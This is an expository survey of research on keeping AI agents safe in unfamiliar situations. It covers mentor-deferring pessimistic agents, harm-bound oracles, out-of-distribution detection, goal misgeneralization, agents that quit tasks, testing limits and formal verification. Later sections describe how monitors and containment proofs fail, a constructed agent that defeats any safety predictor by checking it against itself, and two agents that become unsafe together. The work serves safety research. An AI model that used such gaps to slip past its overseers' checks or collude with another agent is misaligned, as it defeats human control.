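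The designers don't have to describe E or even know that it is dangerous, but they must trust the mentor not to cause it. They also need some idea of how complicated E could be, because c shrinks as E gets harder to describe. Suppose w is 0.01 and c is one in a million, which corresponds to about 20 extra bits of description. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the agent needs 1 − β to be at most 0.01 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁰, so it must take into account models covering 99.99999999% of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter point out that learning from the mentor first can raise w in practice, but it leaves c unchanged.

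The guarantee also depends on how the event E is defined. "The rover drives onto crusted sand" is suitable because the action itself completes the event. "The rover is stuck" may become visible only after the action, in which case the theorem guarantees only that the mentor takes over a stuck rover. To prevent the rover from getting stuck, E would have to be "the rover takes an action likely to get it stuck", which is harder to describe because it depends on facts about the ground. The protection also ends once E has happened, so if the mentor crosses the sand once and survives, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid it.

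### Safety against paralysis

A higher β makes the agent safer but less willing to do anything new. As β approaches 1, the agent considers more twins, so more new actions have a worst-case value of zero and the agent defers to the mentor more often. The theorem applies to good and bad novelty alike, so the caution that keeps the agent from being the first to drive into a pit may also keep it from being the first to find a better route. The probability of deferring still goes to zero over time for any β below 1, but the theorem does not establish how fast.

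The agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run.

They also argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 would outperform a human mentor, because people often fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. That is plausible, but the 20-bit example needed a β with ten nines, not two. Far fewer patterns are that certain, so the argument for competence does not apply to an agent with that much protection.

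### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen achieve a similar effect by changing the rewards that a Bayesian agent considers possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows for a large penalty, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the possible penalty is much larger than any improvement the agent could still make.

If the agent assigns probability p to receiving the penalty forever, its predicted value is at most (1 − p) − L·p. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever that value is −1 or less, so it must do so once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, this threshold is 0.2%.

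New kinds of event raise this probability because the prior covers every computable environment, including those whose rules suddenly change. Such an environment gets more weight if a short program can specify the moment of change. Specifying the first time the rover crosses sand usually takes a shorter program than specifying an arbitrary moment during a routine drive.

In the safety theorem, K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event E, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on E. If

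L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent never causes E before a mentor does, except perhaps while a mentor is in control. Each extra bit doubles the penalty required. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one does not depend on how complicated the environment is. Nor does the protection end with the first occurrence. With a penalty 1,000 times the minimum, the agent cannot cause any of the first 36.

A large penalty weakens the performance theorem, which bounds the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls against its best mentor. Even without the theorem, that sum can be at most T after T steps. With a single mentor and a generous prior probability of 37% for the true environment, the main part of the bound is about 10 · L² · T^(2/3). If K(E) + C is 20 bits, L must be about a million. The bound then stays above T until about 10³⁹ steps, so it gives no guarantee before that point.

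The agent is also impossible to compute. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it may be unable to do anything that requires more skill than its mentors have. They also warn that it might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Pessimism can also work as a separate check on another system's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members have different theories, one of them correct. A majority vote is unsafe if the correct member is in the minority. If the committee instead uses its members' highest estimate of the probability of harm, the true probability can't exceed it. But one badly mistaken member can then block every action, so the method considers only theories that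 are plausible enough.

The method keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest estimate among the kept theories, at every step and for every action the system might consider. This bound does not require independent observations. If observations are independent, a simpler bound uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and estimated harm, but it holds only after an unknown number of observations.

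The test of the method used an agent that chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and any reward above a threshold destroyed it. There were 1,024 equally likely hypotheses at the start, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent was rarely destroyed but earned little. With α close to 1, the check rejected few actions and the agent was often destroyed. Even a check that used the true theory often failed to prevent destruction when it allowed up to a 10% chance of harm per action, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of destruction.

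*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI for this role. The predictor would estimate the harm from another AI system's proposed actions and reject any action whose estimated harm is above a threshold. A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is itself dangerous, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are.

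This theorem defines danger relative to the ideal posterior given the data, not the true environment. If nothing in the data suggests that a crust is weak, an honest predictor may rate a fatal crossing as safe without violating the theorem. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and such mistakes are the main danger in an unknown environment.

### When the truth is not on the list

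The pessimistic agent, the golden handcuffs and the 2024 harm bounds all assume realizability. Without it, the posterior may settle on a hypothesis that predicts ordinary events well and disasters badly. For independent data, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how well they predict the observations. That measure doesn't give extra weight to errors about harm.

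Suppose the rover's wheels really slip on 10% of steps, and the crust breaks with a probability of one in 1,000 per step. The rover starts with two equally likely hypotheses, both wrong:

| | Wheels slip | Crust breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Confident hypothesis | 10% | 1 in a million |
| Cautious hypothesis | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |

The cautious hypothesis is exactly right about the danger, but it loses credibility every time the rover counts its wheel slips. After 500 steps without a break, the odds typically favor the confident hypothesis by about 150 million to one. A pessimistic rover with β = 0.9999 then ignores the cautious hypothesis and underestimates the danger by a factor of a thousand. Pessimism over a list of hypotheses doesn't help once the data have discredited every hypothesis that includes the danger.

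Cohen and Hutter respond by making the list enormous. They consider it innocuous to assume that the true environment is on the list if the list includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate. But no computer can run the resulting agent, and a longer list leaves less prior probability for the true environment, so the agent must be more pessimistic to provide the same protection. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent in the physical world is far simpler than the world itself, so it can't work with an exact description of the world.

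### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped develop, weakens the assumption by letting a hypothesis leave some things unspecified. It builds on credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains these with two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and the other with an unknown mixture. A Bayesian with no reason to favor either color treats both urns as 50–50. A credal set can instead give the second urn a range of probabilities, and the agent values each bet by the worst probability in that range. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that the full theory also attaches an offset term to each distribution.

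In Appel and Kosoy's version, a model assigns each action a set of distributions over outcomes. In every round, the actual distribution can be any member of that set, and it can depend on what the agent has done before. A model is true if the actual distribution is always in the set the model assigns. For example, a household robot's model could give precise probabilities for how objects move and only loose limits on what people might do.

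They measure regret against the best worst-case reward that a true model allows. Suppose driving on the plain always earns 0.6, while a dune field earns 0.9 in calm weather and 0.2 in wind, and the rover has no model of the weather. The worst cases are 0.6 and 0.2, so the rover has to average close to 0.6 in the long run. Even if every day turned out calm, missing the 0.9 would not count as regret. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) uses the same kind of benchmark and calls it easier to compete with than the best hypothesis in hindsight.

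Appel and Kosoy proved that an agent can learn under these weaker assumptions. In an episodic problem with finitely many states, regret over T episodes grows roughly as √T, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any efficient one can achieve the √T rate. Their general upper and lower bounds do not match.

These results do not solve the problem of traps. A true model must cover whatever the environment might do in every round. If one wrong action could reduce all later rewards to zero, a true model must allow a reward of zero for every action. Its worst-case value is then zero, so even an agent that destroys itself in the first round has no regret. The episodic theorem, like earlier ones, relies on resets.

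## Can a system tell that it is somewhere new?

An agent that asks for help, hands over to a fallback policy or declines to act must first recognize when to do so. The theorems about mentors and abstention assume that the agent can compute exactly how far a situation is from familiar ones. A real system has to learn what counts as unfamiliar, usually from data that contain only familiar situations.

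### Saying "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a strict standard for a learner that may decline to answer. In each round the learner sees an input and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", in which case it finds out the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the truth, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a bound polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. The inputs can come in any order, which suits an agent whose own actions affect what it sees next.

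One example is a bar with a group of regulars. One is a troublemaker and another is a peacemaker, and a fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker comes and the peacemaker doesn't. The learner sees who is there and tries to predict whether there will be a fight. With four regulars, A, B, C and D, there are 12 ways to assign the two roles. The learner predicts only if every assignment that is still possible gives the same outcome.

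Suppose A and B come on the first night. There would be a fight under four assignments (A or B as troublemaker, C or D as peacemaker) but not under the other eight, so the learner answers "I don't know". A fight breaks out, which leaves only those four. If C and D come on the second night, there would be peace under all four, so the learner predicts peace without having to ask, even though it has never seen that combination of people.

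Each "I don't know" rules out at least one assignment, so the learner gives that answer at most 11 times. A learner that accepts some mistakes and follows the majority of the remaining assignments makes at most three mistakes. The difference can be much larger. Suppose a rover describes the ground by ten yes-or-no features, and exactly one of the 1,024 combinations is fatal. A learner that must never be wrong may have to answer "I don't know" 1,023 times, while one that predicts "safe" until proved wrong makes a single mistake, which destroys the rover.

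The guarantee also requires realizability. If C and D have a feud of their own, which none of the 12 assignments allows, the learner's confident prediction for the second night is wrong. Some very simple problems are also impossible to learn under this standard. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an interval on a line. If slopes between two unknown values are dangerous, each new slope can fall between the known cases, as with the thresholds of infinite Littlestone dimension, and the rover has to answer "I don't know" every time.

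An agent can recognize what it doesn't know without being cautious. R-max, for example, keeps track of which actions are unknown and seeks them out.

### Learning from familiar examples alone

Many practical systems use out-of-distribution detection, in which a detector learns from familiar examples and flags inputs that seem to come from somewhere else. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is possible. In use, the detector receives a mixture of familiar and new inputs. It succeeds if, for every mixture in a stated class, its error rate approaches the best achievable one as it gets more training examples.

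They proved that no useful detector can do this for every possible mixture, because familiar and new inputs may look alike. Suppose firm and crusted sand look identical to the rover's camera. If 10% of the ground ahead is crusted, the best rule is to call all of it familiar, and if 90% is crusted, the best rule is to call all of it new. In each case, the best rule is wrong 10% of the time. But the training pictures show only firm sand, so they are the same in both cases. Whatever the detector does, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

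Detection can fail even if familiar and new inputs never look exactly alike. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved this for learners that can collect any number of examples in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproving a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Suppose firm sand, which is familiar, comes in a million equally common shades, and crusted sand, which is new, comes in one other shade. After 1,000 pictures of firm sand, the detector has seen at most 1,000 shades. If it flags every other shade as new, it wrongly flags at least 99.9% of the firm sand, and if it flags none, it misses all the crusted sand. More pictures would help, but the detector can't tell how many are enough without knowing how many shades there are.

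The table gives their results for different assumptions.

| What the designer can assume | Can a detector learn, given enough examples? | Can the designer fix a sufficient number in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and new inputs never coincide | Not in general | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, given a limit on the width of the familiar region |
| They never coincide, and the density of one of them changes only gradually, at a known rate | Yes | Yes, given the same limit |
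| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not in general, if two or more numbers describe an input | No |
| As in the row above, and no familiar probability is concentrated on the region's edge | Yes | Not in general |

If the width of the gap between familiar and new inputs is known, the detector can accept any input within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It then never accepts a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region, though this can take a very long time. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly and the gap is a tenth as wide as their region. If one number describes each input, 44 examples are enough to bring the expected rate of false alarms below 1%. If ten numbers describe each input, the same calculation gives 46 billion examples.

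The size of the gap, like a Lipschitz constant, has to come from outside the data. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and standard benchmarks have helpful structure, such as a gap. That is plausible, but nobody has been able to check for the gap in a first-contact deployment.

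### Looking at the new inputs first

A system can do better if it sees a batch of the new inputs, without the right answers, before it decides on any of them. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that this is necessary if the inputs can be anything, because an opponent who finds one error in a fixed classifier can repeat it forever. Errors can also repeat without an opponent. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 might miss signs of COVID-19 in thousands of later scans. Each scan might pass as normal alone, but together they form a suspicious cluster.

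Suppose that dangerous slopes form an unknown interval and that all the rover's training slopes were safe. The interval must then lie in a single gap, either between two neighbouring training slopes or beyond the steepest or gentlest of them. Given a batch of slopes from new ground, the rover refuses all the slopes in any gap that contains more than five of them, and predicts "safe" for the rest. It therefore makes at most five errors, even if an opponent picks the batch.

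Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier of the same kind that agrees with it on the training examples but often disagrees on the new batch.
3. Refuse the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such rival is left.

With n training examples, n new inputs and a class of VC dimension d, the error rate on new inputs plus the share of familiar inputs refused is at most about √(d/n). Intervals have VC dimension 2, so 10,000 examples give a bound of about 1.4%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million would take two trillion examples, compared with about two million if old and new inputs came from the same source. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general.

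The theorem puts no fixed limit on how many new inputs the system refuses. If the new ground looks nothing like the old, the rover may refuse all of it, which is safe only if refusing is harmless. The rule for what counts as dangerous must also stay the same.

A rover might get its batch from pictures taken in orbit, but many agents see new inputs only by acting. The paper suggests that a check can still be useful afterwards, for example in a daily review of images that a filter let through. But a check made afterwards could not prevent an accident such as a rover driving off a cliff.

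### A margin that holds 95% of the time

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses a predictor's past errors to calculate an error margin with a proved success rate. Suppose a rover predicts how far it will slip on each drive, and its engineers have recorded the errors from 99 drives. If the 95th smallest error is 4 centimetres, the next error will be at most 4 centimetres with probability at least 95%.

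The proof is a counting argument. If all orderings of the 100 errors are equally likely, the newest error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99, regardless of how the predictor works or how large the errors tend to be.

Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and it may no longer hold when the system moves to new ground. If the next drive crosses softer sand, where every error is larger than 4 centimetres, the margin's success rate falls from 95% to zero, and nobody could predict that drop from the 99 old errors alone.

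Even on familiar ground, the 95% is an average over situations. If 5% of drives are on sand and the rest are on rock, the margin could fail on every sand drive and still hold on 95% of drives overall, by holding on every rock drive. Very high confidence also requires a lot of data. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a million, the engineers would need records of at least 999,999 drives, because with fewer, even a margin as wide as the largest recorded error would not be enough.

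### Noticing the vase

Recognizing something new is different from knowing what to do about it. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a worktop that held only mugs and ingredients. Once deployed, it finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three. A perfect detector would flag the vase as new, but it could not determine which is true.

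Adding vases to the training data would solve this case but not the case of the next unfamiliar object. The robot could also experiment, but that would mean breaking the vase, so the answer has to come from a mentor or from prior knowledge.

A robot built on a language model might well have that knowledge, because people have written a lot about vases. Plaut notes that a situation can be new relative to a model's later training but familiar from the huge body of text it learned from first. Such knowledge makes a good guess more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The robot must also ignore most new things, because it would get little done if it stopped for every unfamiliar mug.

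### A coin in the wrong place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a similar ambiguity in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agents trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so going for the coin and going for the end earned the same reward. When the coin was then moved to random places, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

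In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained on levels with the coin moved. They used 1,000 levels to compare several rules for when to ask. Under the five rules based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action, the agent asked mostly after reaching the far wall and rarely when it came across the coin. Asking at random at each step worked much better. Deep SVDD, a standard anomaly detector, did about as well as random asking at best, and even then the requests it triggered had no apparent connection with the coin.

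To see what was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules directly on the moved-coin levels, which a designer could not normally do. A rule that used the screen image made the agent ask for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A rule that used only the agent's internal features made it ask on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, because the rule had learned to trigger requests near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin, because nothing in training required the agent to tell the coin from the wall. A detector that relies on those features can't detect that the coin has moved.

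In a follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarizes, asking for help gave the mentor control for the rest of the level. Deep SVDD and another established method, which compares several networks, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Two simple rules did best. Under the first, the agent asked when the probability of its most probable action fell below a threshold. Under the second, which had also done well in 2024, it asked with a fixed probability at every step.

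That rule does not depend on the situation, but an agent that misses the coin is more likely to ask because it spends longer in the level. Plaut points out that the rule works only because going to the wall is harmless. If touching the wall were fatal, the agent would not get that extra time.

More varied training can remove the ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training methods that look for rare levels where the intended goal and its substitute require different actions. These methods prevented the error in some cases. But the training levels must include a few such levels, so the designer has to anticipate the relevant kind of change.

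### What language models know about their own ignorance

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a low top probability might be a sign that the answer is wrong. Plaut and two colleagues tested this with 15 models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models trained for chat, the probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 90% were not right 90% of the time. But the probabilities still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gave 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but rejecting answers below 85% would catch every error. The designer would have to choose that threshold from known cases, so it might not suit new ones.

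Researchers published further tests of this ability in September 2026. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses 3,000 questions whose answers exist but are not available to the model. The questions concern invented entities, events after the model's training ended, obscure facts and values withheld from a document. The test separately measures how often a model holds back, how often it states something false without qualification, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. *AwarenessBench* (2026) has a model answer a question and then, in a separate turn, judge whether it could have answered correctly.

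Training can improve this behavior. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a training method that accounts for how well a model already knows each training example. When models trained this way answered "I don't know", that answer was appropriate more often than with earlier methods, though they gave somewhat fewer correct answers. The comparison used the same data sets as the training, so it doesn't show how well the skill carries over to unfamiliar subjects.

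### Telling agents when to quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent will stop in the middle of a task, which questions of this kind don't test. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users' instructions are well-meant but leave out something important. Another language model scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

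One study tested 12 models with a standard prompt, a prompt that mentioned the option to quit, and a prompt that listed when the agent must quit, for example if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action. Mentioning the option raised the average safety score by 0.17. Listing when to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

Noticing a problem may not be enough to make an agent stop. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. When the agent is only told that it has the option to stop, it recognizes the ambiguity but sends the money to the first address anyway. When it is given the detailed instructions, it stops and asks.

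The experiment lacks an important control, a run with a similar safety prompt that doesn't mention quitting. Without it, as senior author Plaut acknowledges, the experiment cannot separate the effect of quitting from the effect of a prompt that emphasizes safety. The team plans to add this run.

As in CoinRun, another useful comparison would be with an agent that quits at random. An agent that takes no risky action scores 3 for safety, the maximum, so quitting any task at the start earns that score. The last column below shows the safety score each model would get if it quit the same share of tasks at random before doing anything and handled the rest as it did with the standard prompt.

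| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, detailed instructions | Tasks quit | Safety if it quit at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% | 2.11 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% | 0.45 |

An agent that quit the riskiest tasks in time should beat the random figure, but only three of the 12 models did. Some of the others may have quit only after taking a risky step. The safety scores alone are therefore weak evidence that the agents could tell which tasks were dangerous.

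The helpfulness scores are more encouraging. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit at random and earned no helpfulness points when it quit, its score would have fallen from 1.05 to about 0.29, but it fell only to 1.03. However, every ToolEmu task is missing an important detail, so quitting is often reasonable, and the benchmark can't measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work. It also tests ambiguous requests involving familiar kinds of tools, so an agent could do well on it and still fail to recognize a new kind of danger.

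## Can testing or proof before deployment supply the guarantee?

A designer who can't rely on an agent to recognize unfamiliar situations may try to establish its safety before deployment by testing it many times or proving a theorem about it. Tests can estimate how often the agent fails, and a proof can cover more situations than anyone could test. Both depend on what the designer already knows about the environment where the agent will work.

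### The rule of three

Suppose a rover completes n independent test drives without a failure, and its true failure rate is p per drive. The chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn),

which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, a clean record would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n, and call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean drives, the bound is 0.0003.

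Testing is good enough for modest goals. To show that a rover has at most a 1% chance of being lost on a mission, its makers need about 300 missions in a row without a loss. If the rover learns as it drives, each test must be a whole mission that starts with an untrained copy, because a copy that has already learned where the sand is no longer faces the original danger.

Testing for very rare failures takes impractically long. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 34 years for 10,000 copies. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes a similar calculation for a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour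 missions. If a system only just met that target, 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before the first failure. Ten copies, about as many as most test budgets allow, would run for 114,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer can be more confident only by starting out more confident, and then most of the assurance comes from the prior belief rather than the test. A good record with earlier products adds little, because similar reasoning gives a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten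 only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again.

Finding and fixing faults improves a program less as testing continues, because the common faults show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, a twelvefold increase in testing time raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once every 5,000 years or so. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before a repair are weaker evidence that the repaired program is reliable.

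Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 16 days. Cheap computing has made such accelerated testing much easier. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy. They also say their argument doesn't set one numerical limit for all systems, since the limit depends on the evidence available for each.

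### When the ground changes

The rule of three assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the situations met in use. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Since "the rover fails" is an event, its probability can rise by at most d when the rover moves from the test ground to the new ground. With 95% confidence, the failure rate in use is therefore at most about

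3/n + d.

Suppose all the test drives were on firm ground, but 5% of the drives after deployment will cross crusted sand and the rest will be like the tests. Then d is 0.05, and 10,000 tests without a failure guarantee only that the failure rate is at most 5.03%. A million such tests would lower that to about 5.0003%. The failure rate could really be about 5%, since the rover may fail every time it meets a crust.

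The test results are equally likely whether crusted sand always traps the rover or never does, so they are no evidence either way. Tests place no limit on the harm from a hazard they did not include. If the new ground has nothing in common with the old, d is 1 and the bound rules nothing out. Statistics from driverless cars have the same problem when a service moves to a new city.

To support a target of one failure in a billion, d would have to be below one in a billion. Like a Lipschitz constant, d has to come from somewhere other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody could say how much more demanding one environment was than the other. An engineer can test a beam with twice its expected load and infer that it will hold the normal load, but can't do the same with software, which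 often fails on a particular combination of inputs rather than under an identifiable kind of strain.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof doesn't need a sample of situations. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and co-authors propose that developers of high-risk AI systems should supply one, much as builders of critical infrastructure must meet strict safety standards. Their proposal has three parts:

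- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

At the fork, a verifier can prove that going left is safe on left-safe ground and that going right is safe on right-safe ground, but neither proof shows which kind of ground the rover is on. If the world model allows for both, the verifier will reject any plan to take either track.

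Let ε be the proved limit on the probability of harm when the world model is right, and let m be the probability that the model is wrong. The total probability of harm is then at most ε + m. If ε is one in a billion and m is 1%, this limit is about 1%, and a better proof can't bring it below 1%. m weakens this guarantee in the same way that d weakens the one from testing.

An old objection to formal proof, which Littlewood and Strigini made, is that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act physically, a verified program can still act unsafely if the state it observes is wrong or an action does not have its modelled effect. Nobody can infer a model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone, according to the survey *Towards Safe World Models*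 (2026). For example, the rover predicted its wheel slips perfectly but underestimated the crust a thousandfold.

The specification can be wrong too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of agents built on language models, found that automatic translations of ordinary instructions into formal ones usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated instruction gives false assurance.

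Dalrymple and co-authors argue that feasible lines of research could produce such guarantees while keeping the systems competitive. One reply to the objection about models is that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can specify a range for a quantity such as a vehicle's braking power, and the proof then covers the whole range. This helps, but a wider range permits fewer actions, as it did for the vehicle approaching an obstacle, and someone still has to know that the range is wide enough.

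Another reply is that the agent can improve its model as it goes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents this as a vision, in which agents learn models that a verifier can analyze and whose error can be measured. But the error measured in places the agent has visited limits the error elsewhere only under an assumption like those that safe expansion relies on.

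### What exists in 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, but describes sound models of the physical world as still challenging to construct. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the most direct attempt, Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA has cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose system (ARIA, *Funded projects*). Dalrymple and colleagues stopped that part while they were still selecting a team (ARIA, 2025).

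According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme now builds tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified products. It originally focused on controlling physical systems, but now also covers software and hardware verification, with cybersecurity as its main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. The change also moves the work into an area where models can match the world more closely, because a program's environment consists largely of other programs, whose rules people wrote down.

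*Containment Verification* (2026) describes a proof that the software around an AI agent will allow only permitted actions, whatever the agent tries to do. But the proof covers a simplified model of that software, not the running Python code, and the model leaves out timing, hardware faults and the effects of several processes running at once. The paper also reports a case in which every check passed although nothing monitored the relevant actions. A statement such as "every monitored action is safe" is true if no actions are monitored, so the paper recommends checking for such empty proofs.

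Of the methods surveyed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only monitoring during operation has been demonstrated in production, and its guarantees cover one or a few steps. No method had all five properties the survey looked for, which include never approving an unsafe plan, handling large problems and leaving the agent useful. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

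*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumptions part of the guarantee. Its example is a robot that visits patients in a care home. One layer checks the plan against instructions and rules, another checks that engineers certified the robot for its current surroundings, and a third controls its movements. If each layer fails at most 1% of the time, all three work at least 97% of the time. The guarantee is void outside the certified surroundings, where a fallback policy or a person takes over, so the robot needs to detect that it is somewhere new. Bensalem and colleagues list gradual change after deployment among the problems they have not solved.

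### Programs that no checker can judge

Some researchers argue that proof must fail for a more basic reason. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its input-output behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The usual proof that a perfect safety checker is impossible relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If we add a harmful instruction to the end of an otherwise harmless program, the new program is safe exactly when the original never stops. A perfect safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem.

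*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Watching such a program for long enough will reveal a violation if one occurs, but no finite period of watching can confirm that none ever will. Pérez-Acle proved that any correct set of rules for approving programs fails to approve some safe program about as long as the rules' own checking procedure.

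*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this reasoning to a language model that can run programs. For any method of predicting whether such agents are safe, the paper constructs an agent that applies the method to itself, then runs a dangerous program if the method predicts safety and behaves harmlessly if it predicts danger. Restricting the agent to approved tools doesn't solve this if one of them is an interpreter, which runs whatever code the agent gives it.

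Real agents have limited memory and time, so the question is decidable but still hard. Suppose an agent remembers its last 20 entries, each with ten possible values. A checker that can only observe the agent's choices may have to try about 10^20 combinations, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion per second. Even if the checker can read the agent's code, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves every case of such a problem quickly. Franco and Gershenson also show that two safe agents can be unsafe together. For example, one agent only sends the number 7, while the other runs a dangerous program only if it receives a 7.

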